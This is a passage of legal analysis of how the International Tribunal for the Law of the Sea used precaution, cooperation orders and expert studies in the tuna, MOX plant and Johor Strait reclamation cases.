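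Three judges who voted for the tuna measures linked them to precaution in their own opinions. Ivan Shearer, an Australian law professor whom the two applicants had jointly chosen as a judge for the case, did so most directly. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer* (1999), he wrote that the measures were "rightly based upon considerations deriving from a precautionary approach", but he doubted that the principle could by itself require a state to act. Judge Laing concluded that the tribunal had adopted the approach for provisional measures in such a case.

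Because scientists disagreed about whether the stock had recently improved, Treves thought the case was urgent only if the judges applied the precautionary approach to urgency itself. He regretted that the judges did not state this in the order. The sentence on prudence and caution concerns what the three governments should do in future, and he pointed out that the judges needed the same caution in their own decision.

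These opinions are good evidence of how some judges in the majority reasoned, but weaker evidence of how the tribunal as a whole did, because 18 judges voted for the catch limits and most did not explain their votes in these terms. A court that orders measures under uncertainty acts consistently with Principle 15, but it may have another reason for ordering them.

### The argument that the words mean ordinary caution

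Judges order provisional measures before the parties have proved the facts. If they waited for complete evidence, the order would come too late to protect anything. In 1973, nearly twenty years before the Rio Declaration, the ICJ restrained French nuclear tests on uncertain evidence without needing an environmental principle. "Prudence and caution" may therefore describe a practice that courts already followed.

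The judges' treatment of the applicants' request fits this reading. Both applicants asked them to order the parties to follow the precautionary principle, and the judges could have done so if they had meant to apply it. Japan denied that the principle was a rule of general international law, and the judges avoided deciding whether Japan was right.

Treves's opinion also partly supports this reading. He thought it unnecessary to decide whether the precautionary approach was customary law, because he considered the approach inherent in provisional measures, given their purpose of keeping the facts from changing before the arbitrators decide the merits. He noted that Italian, Portuguese and Spanish lawyers call these orders "cautelary" measures, and that Spanish also has the term *medidas precautorias*.

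But ordinary caution does not remove the need to show urgency. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vukas* shares the majority's concern for the survival of the stock but finds no urgency that would allow the tribunal to act. Vukas and Treves had the same treaty and evidence, so their disagreement suggests that judges could reach the tuna order only by taking a generous view of what had to be urgent. Treves based that view on precaution.

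Treves gives the most convincing account of the tuna case. He explains the order without assuming that the tribunal implicitly recognised a new rule of customary law, and he shows where caution affected the result. His account also limits how far later applicants can rely on the case, because under it judges can use precaution to decide whether a situation is urgent but not to decide what to order.

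### What would have come out differently

The tuna case is a poor test of which reading is right, because a judge could have chosen the same limits either to protect the fish or simply to preserve the status quo until the arbitrators decided. Shearer observed that Australia and New Zealand saw the old total of 11,750 tonnes as both a precautionary limit and the status quo.

The table compares the likely results under four rules with what the tribunal ordered.

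| Rule | Tuna | MOX plant |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant must show harm before the arbitrators take over | Probably no measures | No suspension |
| Uncertainty does not excuse inaction | Catch limits possible, if the judges see a serious threat | Suspension possible, but the judges can refuse it for lack of urgency |
| Uncertainty requires action | Some limit on catches | Some protective step, possibly short of suspension |
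| The state creating the risk must prove safety | No experimental fishing until Japan shows that it is harmless | Plant stays closed until the United Kingdom shows that no harm will arise |
| What ITLOS ordered | Catch limits for all three states; experimental fishing allowed within quota or by agreement | Consultation, information and monitoring; no suspension |

The MOX case is more informative because the versions of the principle lead to different results there. Ireland had asked the judges to use the principle when assessing urgency, as Treves had wanted two years earlier. They recorded the request in their summary of Ireland's arguments but did not respond to it, and found no urgency in the short period before the arbitrators took office. The United Kingdom said it had evidence that any risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small", but it did not claim to have proved that there was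 none. If the burden of proof had shifted as Ireland wanted, the United Kingdom would have struggled to meet it, and the judges would probably have had to suspend the plant. The outcome is therefore strong evidence that they did not apply the burden-shifting version.

The refusal to order the suspension is not good evidence against the milder versions of the precautionary principle. A judge can accept that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction and still think that nothing serious will happen within two months. Treves himself agreed with the refusal. The order to exchange information and monitor risks could even count as the protective step that a duty to act requires, though a cooperation order would satisfy almost any version of caution.

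In the tuna case, a burden-shifting rule would have been hard to confine to Japan. Australia was taking more than 5,000 tonnes a year from the same depleted stock, including many juveniles, and could not have proved that its own catch was harmless. Shearer considered whether judges alarmed by the evidence could close the whole fishery or halve the catch, which no party had requested. He thought UNCLOS would not let them, because article 290 allows measures only when a party requests them. He believed the judges could grant part of a request or a modified version of it, together with closely related measures, but could not go further.

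### The burden of proof

Laing denied that the tuna order had explicitly reversed the burden of proof. He thought judges should leave that question for the merits where possible. He worried especially about fisheries, where reversing the burden could be unfair to fishermen unless scientists became more certain about the probable damage.

Judges can still make an applicant's task easier without shifting the burden of proof, by lowering the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. Wolfrum (2001) wrote in *MOX Plant* that the future events judges assess "do not have to be certain: probability is sufficient". Under this standard, an applicant must still bring evidence, and it loses if the judges find the danger merely possible.

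At the merits stage of the pulp mills case, Argentina argued that the precautionary approach in the river treaty required Uruguay to prove that the Orion mill would not cause significant damage. In its 2010 judgment, the ICJ accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina had to prove its claims, and Uruguay had to cooperate by providing the evidence it held.

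The duty to provide evidence is important in scientific disputes because the operator of a plant or fleet usually has most of the data. An applicant who cannot shift the burden of proof can ask the judges to order disclosure, which is much of what Ireland received. However, interim proceedings leave little time to use the data, because ITLOS may rule within a month of the request.

### The advisory opinions of 2011, 2024 and 2025

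In May 2010 the International Seabed Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of eleven ITLOS judges, what states must do when they sponsor companies that explore the seabed. The chamber answered in February 2011 with an advisory opinion, which does not bind states in the way a judgment does. It said that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence, meaning the care one can reasonably expect of a government, and that the precautionary approach is part of this duty. The duty applies even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, if there are plausible indications of risk.

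The chamber then held that the link between due diligence and precaution was implicit in the tuna order, quoting the order's sentence on prudence and caution and the judges' statements about scientific uncertainty. It also saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law, without finding that the trend was complete.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 advisory opinion is the best authority for reading "prudence and caution" as precaution, since it comes from the tribunal's own judges. But it supports a narrower claim than applicants might like, because the chamber treated prudence and caution as a standard for how governments should behave and did not hold that a court may order provisional measures on weaker evidence. This matches the tuna order, which says that the parties should act with prudence and caution. The chamber was also interpreting words written twelve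 years earlier by a differently composed bench, which may have chosen them to avoid the question the chamber was answering.

ITLOS explicitly invoked the precautionary approach in its climate opinion of 21 May 2024, which a group of small island states had requested. It advised that states must apply the approach when they regulate greenhouse gas emissions that pollute the sea, even without scientific certainty. UNCLOS does not mention the approach, but the tribunal found it implicit in the treaty's definition of pollution, which covers substances likely to cause harm as well as those that already have. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, notes in a legal memorandum that the tribunal also read the general duty to protect the marine environment as covering "any type of harm or threat".

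The ICJ followed with its own climate opinion on 23 July 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly. It used the precautionary approach as a guide to interpreting states' climate obligations and as part of the due diligence they owe, but did not declare precaution a separate rule of customary law.

Neither climate opinion changed the conditions for provisional measures, but they may still help applicants indirectly. An applicant must show a plausible right, and a state can now argue that it has a right to have its neighbour take precautions against a plausible risk. If the neighbour is about to start work without assessing that risk, the applicant can argue that the breach is imminent even though scientists dispute the damage. No court has yet accepted this argument at the interim stage. It might fail at the ICJ, which refused measures in the pulp mills case because it thought the final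 judgment could remedy a procedural breach. ITLOS still required a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice in the NORI case in July 2026, more than two years after its climate opinion.

### The harm that a halt can do

Caution can also be an argument against an interim order, because stopping an activity may itself do damage. Laing listed several such objections to the precautionary principle, including the cost of environmental regulation and the chance that a remedy creates new health risks. Shearer quoted the Chilean lawyer Francisco Orrego Vicuña, who observed that scientific uncertainty is normal in fisheries, so a straightforward application of the principle would make any fishing impossible. A fishing ban would be safe for the tuna but would put crews out of work and take food off the market.

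Simple arithmetic shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that an activity is dangerous with probability *p*, that it would cause damage *D* if it is dangerous and continues, and that a halt would cause losses *C* whether or not the activity is dangerous. If the halt would prevent all the damage, it does less harm on average than letting the activity continue when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/*D*. If the damage would be twenty times the losses from a halt, the judges should order one at any probability above 5 per cent. If the damage would be only twice the losses, they need a probability above 50 per cent.

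Judges do not make this calculation, and in the tuna case nobody could have given them a reliable value for *p*. But the formula shows that shifting the burden of proof completely is a mistake, because a rule that stops every activity until someone proves it safe treats the losses from stopping as zero. The formula also favors partial orders when the evidence is weak. A catch limit or a duty to share data causes the respondent much smaller losses than a full halt, so a smaller probability of harm can justify it.

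Japan's programme further complicated the tuna case because it was meant to reduce the uncertainty that the applicants relied on. Japan argued that interrupting it would spoil its scientific validity and make the data already collected less valuable. Laing thought the judges had considered the convenience of all the parties when they let the 1999 programme finish. The concession did the stock little harm, and in later years Japan could continue the research within its quota.

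Principle 15 partly answers the objection, because it applies only to serious or irreversible damage and only to cost-effective measures. A government could refuse to halt an activity when the halt would cost far more than the harm it prevents, and still comply. The principle helps much less when both choices threaten the environment. In Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire, the special chamber thought that suspending Ghana's existing oil operations could harm the sea, so a judge could have cited precaution either for stopping the wells or for leaving them running.

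## Ordering cooperation instead of suspension: the MOX plant

Judges who doubt the evidence can still order a measure that burdens the respondent less than a suspension would. ITLOS did this in December 2001, after Ireland asked it to stop the United Kingdom from opening a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. The tribunal let the plant open and ordered the two governments to cooperate over the risks.

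### What the plant was for and what Ireland feared

Most nuclear reactors run on uranium. Mixed oxide fuel, or MOX, combines uranium with plutonium recovered from used reactor fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Sellafield MOX plant to close*. Sellafield already had a plant, called THORP, for this recovery process, which is known as reprocessing. The site's operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), expected the MOX plant to make money and boost its reprocessing business, according to The Cumberland News' *Sellafield's MOX Plant Cost Taxpayers £2.2bn* (2013). The MOX plant could also have used up much of Britain's plutonium stockpile, some of which could otherwise go into weapons.

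The British government authorised the plant on 3 October 2001, and BNFL planned to introduce plutonium around 20 December. Ireland began arbitration on 25 October, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001) records that Ireland expected routine operation to discharge radioactive material into the Irish Sea. Ireland also feared accidental leaks from the plant and from the ships that would carry radioactive material to and from it. It accused the United Kingdom of failing to assess the risk of a terrorist attack or to prepare for one, and said that the plant's 1993 environmental statement was inadequate and out of date.

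Ireland wanted the arbitrators, in their final ruling, to keep the plant closed until the United Kingdom had met three conditions: a proper environmental assessment, proof that the plant would deliberately discharge no radioactive material into the Irish Sea, and a joint plan against terrorist attacks. The second condition was close to a permanent ban because, as Anderson (2001) noted in *Separate Opinion of Judge Anderson*, the manufacturing process was dry but ordinary cleaning would still release very small amounts of radioactive liquid and gas.

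For the period before the arbitrators took office, Ireland made four requests.

| Ireland's request | What the judges did |
|---|---|
| Suspend the plant's authorisation, or otherwise prevent it from operating | Refused |
| Allow no movement of radioactive material linked to the plant through British waters | Ordered nothing; recorded British assurances about transports |
| Do nothing to aggravate the dispute | Wrote in their reasons that both states "should" avoid this |
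| Do nothing to prejudice Ireland's rights under the final decision | Ordered nothing |

In the tuna case, ITLOS had ordered the measures sought in the last two requests. Here it ordered neither, although Ireland had offered to accept the same restrictions itself.

### Whether the opening could be undone

Ireland argued that some discharges would follow once plutonium entered the plant, and that their consequences would be irreversible. It also called the opening a near-irreversible step in practical terms, because BNFL could not restore the earlier position just by no longer feeding in plutonium. The United Kingdom replied that neither the opening nor the introduction of plutonium was irreversible, but admitted that decommissioning the plant would cause BNFL technical and financial difficulties if Ireland won.

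Ireland and the United Kingdom were partly arguing about different things. Engineers can clean and dismantle a contaminated building if someone pays for it, but nobody can retrieve radioactive material from the sea. The United Kingdom's answer dealt with the building, and for the sea it relied on its claim that the risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small".

The United Kingdom had some support for that claim. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *The Mox Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001) records that at the hearing Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, quoted an Environment Agency finding that the radiation dose from the plant's discharges would be less than a millionth of the dose from natural background radiation. Ireland first answered that the Sellafield site as a whole harmed the Irish Sea.

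Ireland's judge ad hoc, Alberto Székely of Mexico, thought the judges never properly considered this answer. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Székely*, he complained that they looked at the MOX plant in isolation from a complex with a record of accidents, where Britain's own nuclear inspectors had found no "proper safety culture". Looking at the plant alone is defensible, since suspending it would not have stopped discharges from the rest of the site. But BNFL expected the plant to bring in more reprocessing work, which could increase discharges from THORP, and a dose estimate for the MOX plant alone leaves out that increase.

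### From the assurances to the duty to cooperate

The judges did not decide who was right about the pollution. They first placed on record the assurances about transports that the United Kingdom had given on the last day of the hearing. It had promised that opening the plant would lead to no additional sea transports of radioactive material to or from Sellafield, that no MOX fuel would leave the plant until summer 2002, and that THORP would import no used fuel for conversion into MOX in that period. It then clarified that "summer" meant October, a correction missing from the ITLOS press release.

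Ireland thus got most of what it sought in its second request for about ten months, well past early February, when ITLOS expected the arbitrators to be in place. The promise probably restricted the United Kingdom little, because a newly opened plant would have had no fuel to export for some time. It also meant that the judges did not have to decide a difficult legal question. Anderson observed that Ireland's request, read literally, would have required the United Kingdom to stop foreign ships that had a right under UNCLOS to pass through its waters.

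The judges then rejected the suspension in one sentence, finding that, in the short period before the arbitrators took office, the urgency of the situation did not require the measures Ireland had requested. But the plant was due to open on 20 December, inside that period. The judges must therefore have thought either that its opening would not prejudice Ireland's rights or seriously harm the sea before February, or that any prejudice could be repaired, but they did not say which.

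In the next paragraph, however, the tribunal held that the duty to cooperate in preventing marine pollution is a "fundamental principle" of both general international law and Part XII of UNCLOS, which deals with protecting the marine environment. It added that rights arise from this duty and that it may preserve them under article 290. A state can therefore ask a court to protect its right to a neighbour's cooperation before the case is decided, and can obtain a binding order without proving that any pollution will occur.

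Article 290(5) requires urgency, but the judges had just found none for the measures Ireland wanted, and they made no separate finding for the one they chose. The best argument for urgency is that consultation is most useful before a plant opens, and this one was due to open in 17 days. That argument also supports a short suspension, which may be why the judges did not make it.

### The order

All 21 judges, including Székely, voted for a single provisional measure. It required Ireland and the United Kingdom to cooperate and, for this purpose, to begin consultations at once in order to:

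- exchange further information about the possible consequences of the plant's opening for the Irish Sea;
- monitor the risks or effects of its operation for the Irish Sea;
- devise, as appropriate, measures to prevent pollution that might result from its operation.

Each government had to report to the tribunal by 17 December, and the president could ask for more information after that. The measure would apply until the arbitrators made their own decision. The judges refused the United Kingdom's request that Ireland pay its legal costs.

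Two of the three tasks concern a plant that is already operating. The judges did not give Ireland a veto, require the United Kingdom to wait for the consultations to finish, or name anyone to decide which preventive measures were appropriate. If the governments disagreed about a filter or a discharge limit, Ireland could only return to the tribunal or wait for the arbitrators. The first task, exchanging information, was the most definite, because a government would clearly breach it by withholding information it plainly had.

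The order did not prevent the plant from opening, although Greenpeace's *United Nations tribunal judgement should stop UK plutonium MOX plant* (2001) presented it as a reason not to open the plant at all. The closest support for Greenpeace's view is the judges' statement that neither state should aggravate the dispute, since opening a disputed plant arguably does so. But that statement is in the reasons, not in the binding measure, and the judges can hardly have meant it to forbid the opening they had just refused to prevent.

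### Why the judges agreed

The judges voted unanimously but held a wide range of views. In the *Joint Declaration of Judges Caminos, Yamamoto, Park, Akl, Marsit, Eiriksson and Jesus* (2001), seven of them described an "almost total lack of agreement on the scientific evidence" and admitted that the tribunal might have been expected to preserve the existing situation, as it had in the tuna case. Soji Yamamoto had voted against the tuna catch limits, so his signature did not mean he had wanted the same solution here.

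The seven judges gave three reasons for supporting the refusal to order suspension. The United Kingdom had promised no transports in the relevant period and had stated that opening the plant was not irreversible. Their main reason was that the two governments were barely cooperating over the plant, so an order to cooperate was the most effective measure available. They hoped the consultations would lead to a common understanding of the science.

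Their second reason is weak, because Ireland disputed the British statement and the seven judges did not explain why they preferred it. The third is better, but it does not rule out a suspension. A government has a strong reason to hurry consultations if it must hold them before opening its plant, and little reason otherwise. The judges could have ordered a halt until the United Kingdom had exchanged the information, much as Vinuesa proposed five years later in the pulp mills case.

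Thomas Mensah, who had presided over the tuna case, gave the fullest defence of the refusal in *Separate Opinion of Judge Mensah* (2001). He stressed that ITLOS could consider only the short period before the arbitrators took office, and that long-term risks were for them to assess with more information. He did not require the full damage to appear within that period, as long as the tribunal could reasonably foresee it. But he did not think that opening the plant would by itself cause irreversible harm before spring 2002.

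Ireland also claimed procedural rights to consultation and a proper environmental assessment, which it said it would lose permanently once the plant opened. Mensah disagreed, because the arbitrators could order the United Kingdom to decommission the plant or go "back to the drawing board". He thought the United Kingdom ran the greater risk by going ahead, and Wolfrum also thought the British government should decide whether to take that risk. The ICJ reasoned similarly about Uruguay's mills in 2006, but declined to order dismantling in 2010. Mensah's view looks optimistic in light of that result, although Uruguay had breached only procedural duties, whereas Ireland also alleged unlawful pollution.

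Mensah's view of procedural rights is hard to reconcile with the order he voted for. If the arbitrators could repair any failure to consult, Ireland faced no irreparable prejudice to its right to cooperation, and it is unclear what harm the measure was meant to prevent.

Anderson, the British judge, would have refused every measure and only encouraged further contacts in the order's reasoning, as the ICJ had done in the Great Belt case. He pointed out that the plant was more than 100 miles from Ireland and that the European Commission had given it a favourable opinion after independent experts reviewed it. He also thought that existing arrangements already covered monitoring and pollution control, including those under Euratom, the European treaty on nuclear energy.

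Anderson's legal objection was that UNCLOS demands less cooperation than the judges ordered. Article 123, on which Ireland relied, says that states around a semi-enclosed sea "should" cooperate and "shall endeavour" to coordinate, and it lets them do so through regional bodies. To justify broader consultations, the judges also had to rely on general international law. Anderson doubted that a measure based on that wider duty preserved the rights Ireland was claiming before the arbitrators under UNCLOS. The objection has some force, because the arbitrators would be deciding a dispute about UNCLOS. It applies less to article 197, which Ireland also invoked and which requires states to cooperate on protecting the marine environment.

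Rüdiger Wolfrum of Germany defended the broader duty to cooperate, calling it a *Grundnorm*, or basic norm, of Part XII. He saw in it a shift in international law from the interests of individual states towards those of the community. But he was more cautious than the tribunal about inferring a right from that duty. He wrote that a treaty with many members mostly sets out obligations, and that one cannot assume each obligation gives every other member a matching right. He was willing to assume that Ireland had at least a legally protected interest in British cooperation.

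He also defended the refusal to suspend the plant. To protect Ireland's waters, the judges would have had to assess how radioactive the Irish Sea was and what the plant would add, which was the arbitrators' job. If they had relied on the precautionary principle instead, any applicant with a fairly plausible fear could have obtained measures automatically.

Székely was the only judge who wanted the suspension. He considered the 1993 statement "empty and superficial", an unverified assertion by a company whose shares the British government owned, and he thought its inadequacy alone justified stopping the plant. He accused the other judges of giving the United Kingdom the benefit of the doubt when it had offered no evidence. That accusation goes too far, given the Environment Agency finding that Lord Goldsmith quoted. But the judges did not discuss that finding or any other evidence in their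 reasons, so Ireland could not tell why it had lost.

He also thought the order contradicted itself, because the judges found no urgency yet ordered immediate consultations and reports due three days before the plant was to open. He read this as a last chance for the United Kingdom to hear Ireland's views and reconsider.

Székely's opinion also suggests that the judges explained their main decision, the refusal, so briefly in order to reach unanimity. He wrote that he could support the order partly because the tribunal had not expressly found that Ireland had failed to show irreparable prejudice or serious harm. He believed that if he had dissented, the others would have adopted the cooperation measure on that basis, which he considered unacceptable. Mensah, Anderson and Wolfrum all regretted the lack of such a statement or a clearer one.

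### Whether cooperation restrained anything

The first evidence of whether the governments cooperated should be the two reports due on 17 December 2001. They are not listed on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's page for the case, *The MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom), Provisional Measures*. Without them, an outsider cannot tell what information the governments exchanged or whether either proposed a change to the plant.

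The order does not appear to have delayed the plant. Scientific American's *Plutonium Fuel Supplier Shuts Down in Wake of Fukushima Disaster* gives 2001 as the year the plant opened, so BNFL must have started it within four weeks of the order, about when it had planned to. If Székely was right that the consultations were meant to let the United Kingdom reconsider, they did not change its decision. The arbitrators suspended their proceedings in 2003 and never ruled on whether the plant was lawful.

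The plant then failed for reasons unrelated to Ireland. Scientific American reports that it was designed to make 560 tonnes of fuel over ten years but made only 15 because technical failures repeatedly halted production. The Independent, drawing on an internal government review, reports that it was meant to produce 120 tons a year but made less than 14 tons in ten years. On these figures, the plant produced between 1 and 3 per cent of its planned output.

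The operators cut the plant's capacity from 120 tonnes a year to 72 and then to 40, and had to pass some orders to competitors in Belgium and France, according to *UK plutonium and MOX experience*, a critical account by the anti-nuclear group WISE International. By 2009 the plant had produced nine fuel assemblies, bundles of fuel rods that go into a reactor.

The plant's owner, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, announced the closure on 3 August 2011, with the expected loss of 600 jobs (International Business Times UK, *What's Mox?*, 2011). The plant's only remaining customers were ten Japanese utilities, and Schneider (2011), in *Closure of Sellafield MOX Plant Announced*, thought it hard to imagine any of them loading plutonium fuel soon after the Fukushima accident that March. The authority said it wanted to spare taxpayers a future financial burden, according to Power Magazine's *UK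 to Close Sellafield MOX Plant on Fukushima Concerns*. The Independent puts the cost by then at £1.4 billion, against a 1993 estimate of £280 million. The Cumberland News' figure of £2.2 billion probably includes cleaning out and dismantling the plant.

The plant ran at such a small fraction of its intended output that nobody learned what full production would have discharged or how many shipments it would have needed, so this record does not settle the argument of 2001. It does show that a short suspension would have done little harm. A halt until the arbitrators took office would have delayed the opening by about seven weeks, and perhaps by a few months if they had needed time to consider the matter. The judges could not have known that the plant would barely work, but they did know that the delay would be short, and they did not weigh its harm to the United Kingdom against the value to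 Ireland of being consulted before the plutonium went in.

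## Ordering an expert study while work continues: land reclamation in the Johor Strait

In the MOX case, ITLOS told two governments to consult but did not provide for anyone to settle their scientific disagreement. Two years later, Malaysia asked the tribunal to stop Singapore's land reclamation in the Johor Strait. This time the tribunal left the scientific questions to independent experts appointed by the two governments, and it let Singapore keep building.

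### The works and Malaysia's complaints

Singapore has long reclaimed land from the sea because it is short of land. Its area grew from 580 to 680 square kilometres in about thirty years, according to *The Land Reclamation Case* (Koh and Lin, 2006). Tommy Koh was Singapore's agent (its official representative) in the dispute, so the article is an insider's account from one side.

The two projects at issue were at opposite ends of the strait that separates Singapore from Malaysia, one at Tuas in the west and the other around the island of Pulau Tekong in the north-east. Business Recorder put the planned new land at 49 square kilometres.

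Malaysia first objected in January 2002, more than 18 months after the Tuas works began, and complained only that they entered its territorial waters. In March a Malaysian minister, Kasitah Gaddam, said that a narrower sea lane would obstruct ships, according to Malaysiakini's *Row brews over Singapore land reclamation near Malaysia border* (2002). Malaysia hoped to become a regional shipping hub. In April it added complaints about the environment and the narrowing of the channel near Pulau Tekong. It also blamed the works for pollution, damaged jetties and smaller fishing catches.

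Several of these complaints have the same physical cause. New land on one side of a channel narrows it, and the same tide still has to pass through. If a channel loses a tenth of its width and gets no deeper, the water must run about 11 per cent faster. Faster water makes ships harder to handle, washes away the seabed around jetties and increases the fuel that fishing boats use.

Singapore studied the likely impact before starting work around Pulau Tekong in 2001 and found no significant effects, according to Lim's *Reclamation works* (2005). Singapore says it repeatedly asked Malaysia for details of its concerns and received Malaysia's technical studies only on 4 July 2003, the day Malaysia began arbitration. Singapore sent its own reports on 17 July, according to *MFA Spokesman's Comments* (2003), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

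Officials and experts from both sides then met in Singapore on 13 and 14 August and agreed that the talks were useful. Singapore proposed a second meeting and technical working groups. Malaysia would continue the talks only if Singapore stopped all reclamation in the meantime. Singapore refused, and Malaysia went to ITLOS.

### From a general halt to Area D

Malaysia asked the judges to order Singapore to suspend all current reclamation near the maritime boundary or in waters Malaysia claimed, specifically around Pulau Tekong and Tuas. It also wanted full information about the works, a chance to comment on them, and negotiations on any unresolved issues. Singapore offered all three at the hearing, which left only the suspension in dispute.

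Malaysia's suspension request then shrank as well. Its case at Tuas rested on its claim to an area of sea called Point 20, and the judges found no urgency there. At Pulau Tekong, Malaysia's main concern by the end of the hearing was the infilling of Area D, at the south-eastern end of the site, where the planned shoreline would narrow the shipping channel.

Singapore had built a barrier of steel piles on the eastern side of Area D to hold back silt. It would later replace the piles with a revetment, a permanent stone facing that protects a new shore from waves. Once the sand and stone were in place, moving the shoreline would have been slow and expensive. Singapore therefore promised to take no irreversible action to build the revetment until independent experts had completed a study, which both governments would sponsor and pay for.

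### Turning promises into obligations

International judges often deal with a request for provisional measures by writing into their order an assurance, which is a promise a party made at the hearing. The respondent avoids a suspension, the applicant gets some protection at once, and the judges do not have to decide whose scientists are right.

In the MOX and pulp mills cases, the judges recorded the promises in their reasons and ordered nothing further on those points. If the United Kingdom or Uruguay had broken its promise, the other state would have had to argue that the promise itself was legally binding. That argument has a basis, because in 1974 the ICJ held that France was legally bound by its public announcements that it would end its atmospheric nuclear tests. But the injured state would have had to make the argument in a new request, while the harm was under way.

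The Johor judges recorded Singapore's promises in their reasons and went further by ordering both states, as a binding measure, to "implement the commitments noted in this Order". If Singapore had built the revetment early, it would have breached the order as well as its promise.

However, the promise covered the revetment and not the sand. Singapore could have kept filling Area D up to the planned line without building the revetment, and by the time the experts reported it would have been costly to change the design. The judges therefore ordered the two governments to consult on temporary measures for Area D, "including suspension or adjustment", so that the infilling would not undermine Singapore's ability to keep its commitments.

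That was only a duty to consult, and Singapore could have gone on filling if the talks had failed. The arbitrators later recounted the procedure step by step in their award, printed in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Case concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2005), and mentioned no agreement to suspend or adjust the infilling.

### The order of 8 October 2003

The judges based the order on their findings that Singapore had not assessed how its works would affect waters under Malaysian jurisdiction and that harm to the marine environment could not be excluded.

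Singapore's earlier studies did not meet the first point, because the judges were asking about Malaysia's side of the strait. UNCLOS requires a state to assess its planned activities when it has reasonable grounds to believe they may cause significant harmful changes to the marine environment. Judges can determine from documents, within two weeks, whether a state has made such an assessment. So they did not need to choose between the parties' forecasts, and Singapore could hardly insist that there was no harm in waters it had not assessed.

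The judges adopted every measure unanimously:

- The two governments must promptly set up a group of independent experts, on terms of reference that they agree. Within a year, the experts must determine the effects of the reclamation and propose measures against any adverse ones.
- The experts must prepare an interim report on the infilling of Area D as soon as possible.
- The governments must regularly exchange information on the works and assess their risks or effects.
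- They must carry out the recorded commitments and consult on temporary measures for Area D.
- Singapore must not reclaim land in ways that might cause irreparable prejudice to Malaysia's rights or serious harm to the marine environment, "taking especially into account" the experts' reports.

Each government also had to report by 9 January 2004, both to ITLOS and to the new arbitral tribunal.

The direction to Singapore was vague on its own, since Singapore believed its construction was already harmless. The expert study made it more specific. If the experts had reported that a certain shoreline would do serious harm, Singapore could not have kept building out to it without risking a breach. The judges had thus ordered something close to a conditional suspension and left the experts to supply the facts that would trigger it. The weakness was the delay, because Malaysia had little to cite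 until the experts reported.

Singapore presented the outcome as a success, stressing that the judges had not ordered it to stop work anywhere and saying that it had already agreed to a joint study after the August meeting (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal*). Even if it had agreed, the order still made an important difference, because the August talks had broken down over Malaysia's demand that the works stop first. The judges ordered the study without that condition, set a deadline and required reports to two tribunals.

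Kamal Hossain and Bernard Oxman, the judges Malaysia and Singapore had appointed for the case, issued a joint declaration, which Koh and Lin call a rare occurrence. Both also sat on the five-member arbitral tribunal that would have decided the merits.

### The experts and their study

Each government chose two professors of coastal engineering. Malaysia appointed Roger Falconer and Christopher Fleming of the United Kingdom, and Singapore appointed Kees d'Angremond of the Netherlands and William Kamphuis of Canada. Falconer and d'Angremond co-chaired the group. The governments jointly hired a Danish consultancy, DHI Water & Environment, for the detailed studies, and each named an official to liaise with the group.

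Malaysia and Singapore negotiated the terms of reference over several rounds. According to the settlement, the study covered both Pulau Tekong and Tuas, so Malaysia got an expert review of the Tuas works even though the judges had refused to order any measures there. In the meantime, the governments agreed to suspend the arbitration, as Singapore's foreign minister told parliament (Yeo (2005), in *Remarks In Parliament By Singapore Foreign Minister George Yeo*).

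Both of the experts' reports came late. ITLOS had wanted the interim report on Area D "as soon as possible", but the governments did not notify the two tribunals that it was finished until 24 September 2004, about fifty weeks after the order and two weeks before the whole study was due. That was too late for it to do much to guide the infilling during the year. The arbitrators, who had taken over supervision, extended the deadline for the final report to 8 November at the governments' request. The experts delivered it on 5 November, four weeks after the original deadline.

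The experts examined 57 possible impacts, including effects on fishing, navigational safety and the movement of sediment, and unanimously found that none was major. They rated 40 as slight, meaning that the changes appeared in the mathematical model but would probably be too small to detect in the strait. They rated the other 17 as minor to moderate, meaning large enough to measure in the water, and made seven recommendations to reduce them.

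These figures come from Singaporean officials and a Singaporean newspaper, who had reason to stress how small the effects were. But Malaysia's two experts signed the same report, and both governments accepted its recommendations in the Singapore Government's *Joint Press Statement*. The findings do not fully support either side's original case. Malaysia had alleged serious and irreversible damage, which the experts did not find. Singapore had said the works would have no significant impact on the matters Malaysia had raised, but the experts recommended that it reshape part of its new coastline.

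### The 2005 settlement

The experts presented their report to the governments on 22 December 2004, and eighteen days later the two delegations had a draft agreement. They had arranged to meet in The Hague on the two days before they were due to appear before the arbitrators, and Koh and Lin thought this timing put useful pressure on both sides. The governments signed the agreement on 26 April 2005.

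| Problem | What the governments agreed |
|---|---|
| Faster currents in the channel beside Area D | Singapore takes a "bite" out of the planned eastern shore and reclaims a "nose" at the southern tip to replace the lost land |
| Keeping the "bite" deep enough | Singapore dredges it to a depth of 12 metres |
| Eddies around Changi Finger, a thin outcrop of Singapore's main island | Singapore rounds it off |
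| Waves in the harbour | Singapore replaces the steel piles around Area D with stone within 70 months, if it has the resources |
| Erosion around two Malaysian jetties | Singapore pays S$300,000 for works at one, and Malaysia pays for the other |
| Fishermen's losses | Singapore pays 374,400 ringgit, at 5,200 ringgit per fisherman |

The "bite" was the main change. Lim reports that it would reduce maximum current speeds to no more than a tenth above their level before the reclamation. The payment of 5,200 ringgit to each of 72 fishermen also depended on the bite. Koh explained at a press conference that the money covered smaller catches and higher boat costs only until the new shoreline was in place, when he expected the currents to return to their old speed (Koh and Cheong (2005), in *Transcript of Press Conference by Professor Tommy Koh*).

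The agreement also gave an existing joint environment committee the task of monitoring water quality and ecology in the strait. The agreement left the maritime boundary, including Point 20, to later negotiations.

At the governments' request, the arbitrators turned the agreement into a final award on 1 September 2005. This gave Malaysia more security than the agreement alone, because a binding decision required Singapore to redesign the shoreline.

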